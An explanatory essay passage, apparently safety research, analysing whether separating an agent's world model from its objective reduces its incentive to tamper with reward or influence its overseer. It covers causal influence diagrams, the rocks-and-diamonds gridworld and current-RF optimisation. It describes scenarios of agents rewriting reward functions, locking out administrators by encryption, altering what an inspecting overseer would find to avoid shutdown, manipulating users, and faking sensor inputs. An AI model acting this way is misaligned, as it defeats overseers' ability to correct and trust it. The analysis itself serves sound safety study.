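# Does separating an agent's world model from its objective reduce its incentive to influence its overseer?

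## World models, objectives, overseers and incentives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from a numerical signal called reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. Developers have trained chess programs, robots and language models this way. In a game, the rules determine what earns reward. In other settings, a person or process, called the overseer, has to judge and correct the agent. The overseer might be a person who rates an assistant's answers, a program that computes a score from sensor readings, or a company that decides whether to retrain the system or shut it down. Because the overseer is in the same world as the agent, the agent's actions can affect it, and sometimes the easiest way to get more reward is to influence the overseer instead of doing the task.

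Some agents store a model that predicts the world separately from an objective that scores the predictions, and choose actions by combining the two. Others are a single trained mapping from observations to actions. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the separated design gives an agent less reason to influence its overseer. They disagree partly because they use "world model", "objective" and "incentive" loosely, and an argument that holds under one meaning of these terms can fail under another.

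### Planners and model-free learners

Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the standard terms. A state describes the environment at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks actions. After each action the environment moves to a new state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to what happened. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. The value of a state is the expected sum of rewards from that state onwards.

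The agent usually starts out knowing neither the transition function nor the reward function, and there are two broad ways to handle this. One is model-free learning, in which the agent learns behaviour directly from experience. In Q-learning, a common example, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward it just received plus its highest estimate for any action in the next state, and it acts by picking the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't store a prediction of the next state. Policy-gradient methods can do without these estimates too, and adjust the policy directly so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. Both kinds of training produce an end-to-end policy, with no separately stored model or objective.

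A planner has a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next given the present state and an action. One widely used planning method, model predictive control, solves this problem at every step, counting the present state as $s_0$:

$$\max_{a_0, \dots, a_d} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R(s_d, a_d) + \hat V(s_{d+1})\big]$$

In words: take a candidate sequence of actions, let the world model predict the states it leads to, add up the rewards that $R$ gives those states, and add an estimate $\hat V$ of whatever lies beyond the planning horizon $d$. Do this for many sequences, execute the first action of the best one, then plan again. The world model predicts and $R$ judges. (The term $\hat V$ already blurs the line a little, because a learned value estimate mixes facts about the world with facts about reward.)

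The division lets an engineer change $R$ and keep the world model. A model-free learner has no separate world model to keep, and its policy is more tightly coupled to the reward structure of its training, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The term "world model" has more than one meaning. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that in model-based reinforcement learning the designers decide where the model is and how it is learned, while researchers also report finding map-like representations inside networks that were not designed to contain a world model.

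The objective, too, may be written by an engineer or learned by the system. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand for tasks less clearly defined than a board game. In reward modelling, a person supplies feedback, such as comparisons between two attempts, demonstrations or ratings, and a training procedure fits a reward function to that data. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) writes the resulting reward at step $i$ as $M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1})$, where the learned reward model $M$ scores the state $S_i$ given all the feedback $D$ received so far. The objective therefore keeps changing as long as new feedback arrives.

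### What "separation" can mean

A factored agent has a separate world model, a separately stored objective, and a decision rule that scores predicted futures with that objective. Many systems have only one or two of these components, though discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish them.

MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns a world model and plans with it by searching a tree of possible moves. The same model also learns to predict reward from the rewards the agent has observed, so MuZero plans without a separately stored objective. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider the difference between a stored objective and a learned reward prediction decisive, because a model fitted to observed reward will predict high reward for tampering once its data contain a few episodes in which tampering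 increased the reward. For an objective to count as separately stored in the sense they need, the agent must have what they call query access, meaning that it can find out how much reward any state would bring without visiting it.

An agent can also use a world model during training but not afterwards. Murphy's survey describes "background planning", in which the world model generates imaginary experience and a learning algorithm uses that experience to train a fast, reactive policy. At run time the policy acts without using the model or the objective, so the separation exists only during training, and the overseer deals with an end-to-end policy.

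An agent can also have a separate objective without a world model that simulates the future step by step. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter built such an agent for a small grid of rocks and diamonds. They trained one value function for the number of rocks in a goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and the current reward description determined which of the two the agent maximised. "Separation protects the overseer" is therefore several claims, and evidence about MuZero-like planners bears on a different one from evidence about planners with query access.

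### Routes to the overseer's judgement

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the reward the agent sees always equals the true reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. It holds in a simulator because no action inside the simulation can affect the channel that delivers the reward. But an agent in the real world gets its reward from a computer or a person that its actions might affect.

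Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways an agent can get reward without doing the task. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the existing objective. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that produces the reward. They classify tampering by which part of that process the agent interferes with.

- Reward function tampering changes the implemented function that turns states into reward. Suppose a device receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, one that replaces the reward function with a version that always pays the maximum.
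- Feedback tampering works on the overseer's feedback, or on the data drawn from it, from which the objective is learned. Kumar and colleagues' example is a personal assistant that encourages its user to play addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and to satisfy, and the ratings go up. No one has touched any code.
- Input tampering falsifies the information about the world that the objective receives. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. The reward function is intact and does exactly what its designers intended, on false data.

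Everitt and Hutter cite a real case of input tampering, in which a simulated robot rewarded by its trainers for grasping an object learned to hold its hand where a human viewer would think it had grasped it. The categories are not sharply separated. Kumar and colleagues note that corrupting a function once is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step if the agent ends up observing identical feedback. The categories are still useful because a design that closes one route may leave another open. For example, preventing anyone from rewriting the reward function does not help if the user's tastes have shifted.

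### Incentives, abilities and behaviour

An agent has an incentive to influence a variable when doing so is a way to score higher on what it optimises. This describes the structure of an optimisation problem and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings or plans. It applies even to a system that has finished training and no longer receives reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system can be treated as an optimiser of its training reward if doing so predicts its behaviour well.

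An agent may have an incentive to rewrite its reward function but lack the ability. Isolating or encrypting the reward function limits the agent's ability to tamper with it, but Everitt and Hutter doubt that this will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They focus on designs under which tampering would gain the agent nothing, however capable it became. They treat incentives as a guide to behaviour in the limit of increasing capability, but acknowledge that in practice behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed.

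It is hard to infer an agent's incentives from its behaviour. An agent that never tampers may not have discovered how, and one that corrupts its feedback may have done so by accident while exploring. The environment may also corrupt the feedback whatever the agent does. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep the feedback mechanism in working order. They recommend measuring how much corruption occurred and how well the agent did the intended task, and comparing both against a baseline agent. This is sensible, but a count of tampering events alone cannot show whether the agent had an incentive to tamper.

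### Causal influence diagrams

The standard tool for reasoning about an agent's incentives is the causal influence diagram, a graph with three types of node. A square is a decision the agent makes. A diamond is a utility, a number the agent tries to maximise (if there are several, it maximises their sum). A circle is a chance variable, which is anything else that can vary. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the first node causally affects the second. Arrows into a square are dotted and show which variables the agent can see when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

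*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends posts to a user and earns utility from clicks. The square is the choice of posts, the circle is the user's opinions, and the diamond is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. A second path runs from posts to the user's opinions and from there to clicks. The designers are happy for the system to earn clicks through the direct arrow, but earning them by influencing the user's opinions is manipulation.

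To say exactly when the system has a reason to use that route, the paper defines an instrumental control incentive. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the total utility, $X$ the variable in question and $D$ the decision. Imagine that $X$ takes the value it would have had under some decision $d$, while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made, and write the resulting utility as $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, under every optimal policy,

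$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid o\,\big] \neq 0,$$

where $o$ is what the agent sees when it decides. For the recommender: show the user one set of posts, but give the user the opinions that a different set would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, opinions are a lever. The definition asks whether control of $X$ would make a difference, in either direction, so a reason to protect $X$ from change counts just as a reason to change it does.

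The diagram's structure is enough to check whether such an incentive is possible, without computing these expectations. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, $D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$. In the recommender's diagram, opinions lie on such a path. In the paper's redesigned system, utility comes instead from the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from actual opinions to utility, and with it the incentive to shift those opinions. That conclusion depends on the model predicting what the original user would click, unaffected by any changes that earlier posts caused.

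In the "if and only if" result, a diagram "admits" an incentive when at least one system it describes has that incentive. If there is no path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the utility, so $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ equals $\mathcal{U}$ in every circumstance, whatever numbers are attached to the arrows. This rules out the incentive for every system the diagram correctly describes. If there is a path, the proof shows only that *some* choice of numbers along the arrows produces an incentive. A particular recommender might have the same diagram but no incentive, because its users' opinions have no effect on how often they click. For the same reason, a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or which of two is stronger.

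Even a finding of no incentive depends on the analyst having the causal structure right, because one missing arrow can hide a path. The result concerns only optimal policies, so it does not cover mistakes. It also does not rule out side effects, since every optimal policy might happen to change $X$ in some particular way even though the change does not help the agent achieve its objective.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) used an earlier definition, the "intervention incentive", which is present whenever the agent would score higher if it could set $X$ at will. By that definition, the recommender has an incentive to change the opinions its users held before they saw any posts, which no recommendation can do. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this counts events an agent cannot feasibly bring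 about, so the 2021 definition covers only what is downstream of the decision. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a way to train agents to optimise only over short horizons, derives its main theoretical result from the path criterion.

For an agent that acts over many steps, one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, or fix the policies for later decisions and analyse the present one. Everitt and Hutter, whose diagrams contain several decisions, also classify incentives by the paths from $X$ to a utility. If every such path passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing $X$ only by making it more informative, as when a robot wipes its camera lens. They reserve the term "tampering incentive" for cases where some path from $X$ reaches a utility without passing through such an action.

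### Rocks and diamonds

The same authors supply a toy world small enough to check all this by hand. An agent moves about a grid five squares wide and pushes objects, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. The grid holds one diamond, three rocks and, at the top right, a goal area. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each time step the agent's reward is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

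The weights start at $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, which matches what the user wants. But each weight has its own tile in the bottom row of the grid, and when the agent stands on that tile, the weight flips between $+1$ and $-1$. The tiles represent the computer that runs a real robot's reward program.

An agent that delivers the diamond and leaves the rocks alone earns 1 per step. If it delivers the diamond and one rock, it earns $1 - 1 = 0$. If it first walks over the rock tile and then delivers the same two objects, it earns $1 + 1 = 2$, while the user, whose wishes have not changed, still values the result at 0. More rocks in the goal area widen the gap between the agent's reward and the user's valuation. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive does best by flipping the rock weight and delivering the diamond and as many rocks as it can.

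In the diagram, each moment has a circle $S_t$ for the positions of the agent and the objects, a circle $\Theta_t$ for the two weights, and a diamond $R_t$ with arrows from both. The agent's first action $A_1$ can affect reward through the next state or the next weights. Along $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, the agent earns reward legitimately by changing the state, while $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ is tampering. Because the tampering path exists, the criterion allows for an incentive to tamper, and the arithmetic shows that this agent has one. If the three rocks are removed from the grid, the arrows can stay the same, but the rock weight is now multiplied by zero, so the agent gains nothing by flipping it. An agent that then crosses the rock tile because the tile is on its way to the diamond changes its reward function without an incentive to do so.

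Everitt and Hutter adapt the grid to other kinds of tampering, for instance by replacing the tiles with an expert and a fool who can each tell the agent what the user values. They also consider an agent that scores every predicted future with the current weights, a rule they call current-RF optimisation. In the diagram for this agent, no arrow runs from $\Theta_2$ to the rewards the agent pursues with its first action.

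## The case for separation: judging every future by the present objective

An agent that maximizes reward in the rocks-and-diamonds grid benefits from visiting the rock tile first. The best argument for separating the world model from the objective is that a planner with the same knowledge of the grid gains nothing by going there if it scores every future with its present weights.

### Two ways to score a plan

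Call the present step $k$ and the last step $m$. A standard planner chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\Big],$$

where $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ is the reward that the state $S_t$ brings when the weights are $\Theta_t$. A planner that uses current-RF optimisation (RF is short for reward function) chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)\Big].$$

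The two formulas differ in one subscript. The first scores each future step with the weights in force at that step, so a plan can score higher by changing them. The second scores every step with $\Theta_k$, the weights in force during planning. The agent can't raise its score by altering $\Theta_k$, because those weights are already fixed when it picks its action.

Everitt and Hutter write out both procedures, which differ in what the world model must predict. The standard agent has to predict the rewards it will receive, and therefore what will happen to the weights. The simplest current-RF agent predicts only the states and calculates their rewards itself.

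The standard planner's diagram contains the tampering path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. In the current-RF planner's diagram for its first decision, the arrows into the rewards start at $\Theta_1$, which comes before the decision. This removes the tampering path but leaves the path through the state. A longer path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, can also remain, because new weights will change what the agent does next. Agents that plan for this change are called time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering), and agents that plan as if it would not happen are called TI-ignoring. The difference matters most when an overseer wants to change the weights.

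Suppose a planner is choosing between two plans, each with ten scored steps. The honest plan takes two steps to get the diamond into the goal area, where it stays for the other eight. The tampering plan takes four steps to flip the rock weight and push a diamond and a rock into the goal area, where both stay for the other six.

| Plan | Score with the weights in force at each step | Score with the present weights |
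|---|---|---|
| Honest: diamond in the goal area for 8 steps | $8 \times 1 = 8$ | $8 \times 1 = 8$ |
| Tampering: diamond and rock in the goal area for 6 steps | $6 \times (1+1) = 12$ | $6 \times (1-1) = 0$ |

Both planners score delivering the diamond at 8, but the standard planner scores tampering at 12 and so tampers, while the current-RF planner scores it at 0 and delivers the diamond. They use the same world model, which correctly predicts that stepping on the tile will flip the weight, and differ only in their scoring rule. An engineer could therefore store the reward formula separately from the world model and still get an agent that tampers, by combining the two with the standard planner's rule.

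In a third plan, the agent flips the rock weight but delivers only the diamond, and the detour adds one step. This plan scores 7 under either rule, so both planners prefer the honest plan. If the tile lies on the way to the diamond, flipping the weight adds no steps and the plan ties with the honest one at 8. A TI-ignoring planner then has no reason either to step on the tile or to avoid it. The second rule therefore removes a motive for tampering but doesn't guarantee that the weights will stay as they are.

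Everitt and Hutter describe a more realistic case, an imagined program that looks after a company's computers and is rewarded for the system's performance and security. The program notices a variable in memory that tracks its reward perfectly. It sets the variable far above its normal range, then encrypts the whole system with a secret key so that nobody can lower it again. This is the best plan available if plans are judged by that variable, but it presumably scores very badly under the reward function the program had before the change, because it locks everyone out of the system. A current-RF planner would therefore reject it.

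The planner chooses among scores that its present hardware computes, and that hardware gives the tampering plan a 0. The 12 in the table is what the changed hardware would produce later, so it plays no part in the choice. This answers the objection that every planner of this kind is a reward maximiser underneath, since one part of its hardware computes a score, another picks the action with the highest score, and any way of raising the score should therefore do. The answer seems right for the idealised agent, but it depends on Everitt and Hutter's assumption throughout that time comes in discrete steps, so the evaluation is over before the action starts. A real computer takes time to plan and keeps its intermediate results in memory, which leaves more room for interference than the diagram shows.

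### From the Gödel machine to current-RF optimisation

The idea appeared before it had its name, in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), which describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code. One part of the program deals with the environment, and another searches for proofs. The program carries out a rewrite only after it finds a proof that switching now brings higher utility than leaving the code alone. Schmidhuber argues that such a machine could not swap its utility function for a bogus one that promises enormous rewards, because it would first have to prove that the swap is useful according to its present utility function. Everitt and Hutter think this may have been the first encounter with reward function tampering, and they take their solution from it.

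The Gödel machine also shows that the solution achieves little with the wrong objective. Schmidhuber's standard example of a utility function is the expected sum of the reward inputs the machine will receive until the end of its life. A machine with that function would leave it unchanged but could still try to manipulate the inputs. Schmidhuber acknowledges a similar possibility, that a machine rewarded for repeating one "pleasure center-activating" action forever may delete most of its software, including the part that looks for proofs, to repeat the action faster. Keeping the utility function fixed does little to protect an overseer who supplies those rewards by hand.

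In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it too. In 2011 Daniel Dewey contrasted reward maximisers with what he called observation-utility maximisers. A reward maximiser tries to bring about futures in which it receives a lot of reward, so it has reason to predict, and perhaps manipulate, whoever gives the reward. An observation-utility maximiser applies its own utility function to the history of its actions and observations. It would want to alter that function only if the function assigned higher utility to futures in which it was altered.

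*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has the contrast in its shortest form. Its "utility agent" picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\, u(s),$$

where $B$ is the agent's belief about which state will follow and $u$ is its utility function. No reward signal appears anywhere in the formula. Such an agent playing chess would aim for a winning position on the board, while a reinforcement learner would try to make its sensors report the maximum reward. The paper adds that the difficulty lies in specifying $u$.

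Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) compared four kinds of agent that can modify themselves (reward-seeking, goal-seeking, predictive and knowledge-seeking). It used a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit, which tests whether an agent would choose to modify itself to its own detriment. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent will not modify itself at all if it requires every modification to bring a strict gain in value, as judged by its present utility function.

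*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest treatment from this period. Its running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface, submitting moves as strings and getting back the state of the game and a reward. Because of a bug in the interface, a certain string replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether the agent submits that string depends on how it values the future, and the paper considers three ways it could do so.

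A *hedonistic* agent, which follows the first rule from the grid, scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Replacing that function with a constant 1 is therefore optimal, whatever happens in the chess game. With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives a total of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, which no policy can beat. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play chess. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that it can keep receiving its score, and it may be hard to stop.

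An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function but predicts its later behaviour as if self-modification could not change that behaviour. All self-modifications look equally good to it, so it may accidentally make one that damages it.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and it predicts how a modified version of itself would act. A realistic chess agent leaves the bug alone because an agent that gets the maximum for any move will win fewer games. The proof starts with an agent that is acting optimally by its first utility function and could hand over to a successor that, after some observation, would do worse by that same function. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so handing over would lower its expected utility compared with staying as it is. An optimal agent therefore won't hand over, and the same reasoning applies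 at each later step.

This result is stronger than Hibbard's, and the difference matters for safety. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The ignorant agent also has such a policy, but many harmful policies are just as good by its standard. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, however the agent breaks ties. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any moment, so the result doesn't depend on keeping the agent weak. The guarantee covers only the actions the agent really takes, and it measures harm by the first utility function, which is assumed to capture what the designers wanted.

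In a 2019 paper, revised in 2021, Everitt and Hutter applied the idea to reinforcement learning with a changeable reward function and named it current-RF optimisation. Their diagrams made it easier to see what the earlier proofs had relied on.

### When the objective is not private, or not about the state

The argument relies heavily on two assumptions about the objective. First, the objective is *private*: it affects the world only through the agent's own actions, so the diagram has no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $S_3$. Second, it is *state-based*. The present reward function scores the state of the world regardless of what the reward function will be, so no arrow runs from $\Theta_2$ to the agent's present-objective reward for step 2. The 2016 proof states the same two requirements differently: neither the agent's beliefs about what it will observe nor its utility functions may depend on its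 modifications. The grid with the tiles satisfies both requirements.

An agent's objective is no longer private when others can read it and react to it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a highly capable AI might rewrite its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. This works only if other agents can see at least part of the function. For example, a promise is more believable when others can see that the machine wants to keep it. Everitt and Hutter accept the point and mention games between programs that can read each other's code, where changing one's reward function can be essential to getting a good contract. Orseau and Ring's setting also gives the environment read-only access to the agent's description.

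The grid can show the failure. Put a gate in front of the goal area and a second robot beside it that wants rocks delivered. The robot can read the agent's weights and opens the gate only when the rock weight is $+1$. With the gate shut, the honest plan scores 0 over ten steps. Suppose the agent can flip the weight, get through the gate and have the diamond in place for the last five steps, with no rocks. By its *present* weights that plan scores 5, so the current-RF planner goes to the tile. (A planner that foresees its later self pushing rocks in as well would subtract something for them.)

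People can inspect a separately stored objective, and the overseer may well be the one reading the weights. A sensible overseer who found something alarming there would shut the agent down. The content of the objective would then affect what happens by a route other than the agent's actions, so an agent that wants to keep delivering diamonds has a reason to alter what the overseer will find. Inspection is one of the obvious benefits of storing the objective separately, but it can undo an assumption behind another benefit, that the objective affects the future only through the agent's actions.

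The state-based assumption fails when an objective refers to its own score. Suppose the agent's stored objective gives one point for every step at which the reward program outputs at least 2. The honest plan, which earns a reward of 1 at each of eight steps, gets no points, while the tampering plan gets 6 under the objective the agent holds now. Judging every future by the present objective doesn't help if that objective is to have a high reading. "Maximise the reward you receive" is one such objective. An engineer can store it in its own module and apply the second rule to it, and the result is a standard reward maximiser. Everitt and Hutter similarly remark that ordinary reinforcement learning can be fitted into decision theory with a trivial utility function that just adds up the rewards.

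Designers could instead write an objective that penalises any change to itself. Everitt and colleagues count it as an advantage of their result that this is unnecessary. Some modifications are good, such as those that make the agent's code faster without changing its behaviour much, and it may be hard to write a rule that permits only the good ones.

Even with both assumptions, the rule protects only the objective. Suppose an assistant's stored objective scores how pleased its user looks. The user's mood is part of the state, so the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ runs through it, and flattery scores well by the present objective. Everitt and Hutter say that their designs leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function. When the overseer is part of what the objective measures, most of the difficulty lies in specifying that function.

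### Scoring states that nobody has visited

To give the tampering plan its 0, the planner has to work out what a diamond and a rock in the goal area are worth at the present weights before it has pushed anything there. Current-RF optimisation therefore needs query access to the reward function. Everitt and Hutter expect this to be feasible in many applications, since the reward function is usually a computer program the agent can call. In the grid, the designers would give the agent the reward formula and tell it which tiles hold the weights.

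In practice, the reward function must accept as input whatever the world model produces. A planner that predicts the coordinates of objects, for example, cannot use a reward function that takes camera images. Engineers can train the reward function on the agent's internal representation, or define it in terms of observations and have the world model predict those. Letting the agent query the reward function may speed up learning, because the agent then has to learn only how the world behaves.

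A model-free learner has no reward function it can query. A Q-learning agent in the grid only receives a reward after each step, computed with the weights in force at that moment. Suppose that while exploring it crosses the rock tile and later pushes a rock into the goal area. It receives $+1$, where the old weights would have given $-1$. The update raises its estimate for the push and, over many episodes, for the steps that led to it, including the step onto the tile. The agent can't rescore the episode with the old weights, because it never had access to them, only to the rewards they produced. Modification-Considering Value Learning, a more recent training method, is meant to give such learners a substitute for the reward function they can't query.

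Separating the world model from the objective does contribute something here, because the world model predicts states the agent has not visited and the stored objective scores them.

A planner may need scores for thousands of imagined states before every action, which is more than a human overseer can rate. With reward modelling, the planner can query a fitted model instead, but the agent's own experience then helps to shape the objective.

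### Scoring what the agent believes

So far the agent has been able to see the whole grid. When it sees only part of the grid, a planner that scores its predicted camera images can raise its score by altering its view. In another version of the grid, Everitt and Hutter let the agent see only four squares, above and to the right of it, and reward it for each diamond in its latest view of the goal area. Two tiles let it stick a fake diamond or a fake rock onto its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, but trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent earns the most reward by covering its view with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area.

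Current-RF optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the weights never change and the present ones assign $+1$ to a fake diamond in the view. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied the general problem by offering agents a "delusion box" that gives them control over their own inputs. The box undermined three of the four kinds of agent they considered, including the goal-seeking kind, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as intended.

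Hibbard's remedy is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The world model supplies these beliefs as well as predictions. To predict what it will see next, the agent keeps a running summary of what it has seen so far, called its belief state. In the grid, the view starts out clear and can become clear again, so keeping track of where the real diamond is, even while the fakes cover it, helps the agent predict its future views accurately. An objective computed from this belief state gives no extra reward for a picture on the lens. An end-to-end policy may well track the diamond somewhere inside its network too, but its designers haven't set that information aside for an objective to use.

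For the remedy to work, the objective must decode the agent's belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by getting into beliefs that the objective decodes wrongly. The encoding of beliefs must also stay the same. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 and not in state 2. One world model might encode this as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and a retrained one as $(0.1, 0.9)$. An objective designed for the first encoding would reward the opposite behaviour after the retraining, although nothing in the world had changed. Everitt and Hutter's answer is to have the agent evaluate futures with its present world model as well as its present objective. Finally, the observations must reveal, at least sometimes, whether the task is done, because no objective can recover information that never reaches the agent.

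### LeCun's fixed cost and Bengio's Scientist AI

Two of the best-known researchers in machine learning now advocate designs that separate the world model from goals. Both present these designs as safer, though the designs rely on different elements.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, described what he calls objective-driven AI in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One module estimates the present state of the world, and another, the actor, proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the results, and a cost module scores the predicted states, with lower scores being better. The actor then adjusts the sequence to lower the cost, as in model predictive control. The cost module combines a built-in intrinsic cost, which holds the agent's basic drives, with a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun wants neither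 learning nor outside modification to be able to change the intrinsic cost, so that the agent doesn't drift into bad behaviour.

LeCun has kept to this position. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal to hardwire systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails including submission to humans and empathy. In 2026 AMI Labs, the company he founded on leaving Meta, similarly described building systems that use world models to predict the consequences of their actions and plan within safety guardrails.

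This design uses all three ingredients: a world model, a separately stored objective and a rule that scores predicted futures with it. But the safety claim depends mainly on the objective being fixed. If the cost module really can't change, then $\Theta_t$ equals $\Theta_k$ at every step, the two scoring rules agree, and the 12 in the table can't arise. That is a limit on what the agent can do, and Everitt and Hutter doubt that such limits hold against very capable agents. The scoring rule provides a second defence. The planner feeds predicted states into the current intrinsic cost module, so by that measure an agent would gain nothing from a plan to rewire the module, even if it found a way. The trainable critic lacks this protection because it learns from costs the agent has recorded, as planners that predict reward from experience do. Fixing the cost also doesn't protect the inputs, because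 the module scores whatever the perception module reports. And if nobody can modify the intrinsic cost, the overseer can't correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further and remove the objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. It has a world model that generates theories to account for the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both are meant to represent uncertainty explicitly, so that the system doesn't become confident in one theory when several fit. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

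Scientist AI relies on only the first of the three ingredients. Its training objective is to make its probabilities accurate, but the finished system is not supposed to prefer one future over another or choose its answers by their effects. The protection therefore does not depend on $\Theta_k$ and $\Theta_t$. In terms of the diagrams, no path should run from an answer, through its readers, to a score. This is a demanding requirement for training, because predictions can change what happens when people act on them. If the developers reward a forecast for coming true after its readers have seen it, they restore that path, and the system would score better by making self-fulfilling forecasts.

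Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems, which is one of several uses. A separate agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. People have to define harm and set the threshold. The separation here is between two systems, and the agent can be of any kind, including an end-to-end policy. It keeps whatever incentives its training gave it, and it may gain a new incentive to propose harmful actions that the guardrail will rate as safe.

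## The case that a learned objective can bring the incentive back

The current-RF planner in the ten-step example scores the tampering plan at 0 because its designers gave it the reward formula. The best-known planners that learn their own world models have no such formula. They learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received and plan with that prediction.

Such a planner still has a world model and something that scores futures, but its training data determine what the score measures. If the score tracks the task, the argument for separation survives. If it tracks the reward signal, a sensor reading or the overseer's approval, the planner has an incentive to influence that instead, and a more accurate world model only makes it better at doing so. This can happen even if all the feedback is already in and the objective will never change again. (An overseer who goes on giving feedback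 adds a further problem, because the planner can then foresee changes to its own objective.)

### Predicting reward instead of querying it

In the simplest case, training picks the reward predictor $\hat R$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \big(\hat R(x_t) - R(S_t;\Theta_t)\big)^2,$$

where $x_t$ is whatever description of the situation the predictor receives and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ is the reward that arrived at step $t$. With plenty of data, the best fit gives each situation the average reward that came with it. The targets contain $\Theta_t$, the weights in force when each reward arrived. No training example shows what a state would have been worth at the old weights after a flip. That is why Everitt and Hutter insist on query access: a predictor fitted to received reward ends up approximating the standard planner's scoring rule, even if the designers had the other one in mind.

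Suppose the agent in the grid has trained without ever crossing the rock tile. In every episode, a diamond in the goal area brought $+1$ and a rock brought $-1$, so the predictor scores the two together at 0. The world model correctly predicts that stepping on the tile will flip the weight. But a flipped weight has never affected any reward in the data, so a predictor that ignores the weight fits perfectly. The tampering plan scores $6 \times 0 = 0$ and the honest plan scores 8, so the agent delivers the diamond, as the current-RF planner would.

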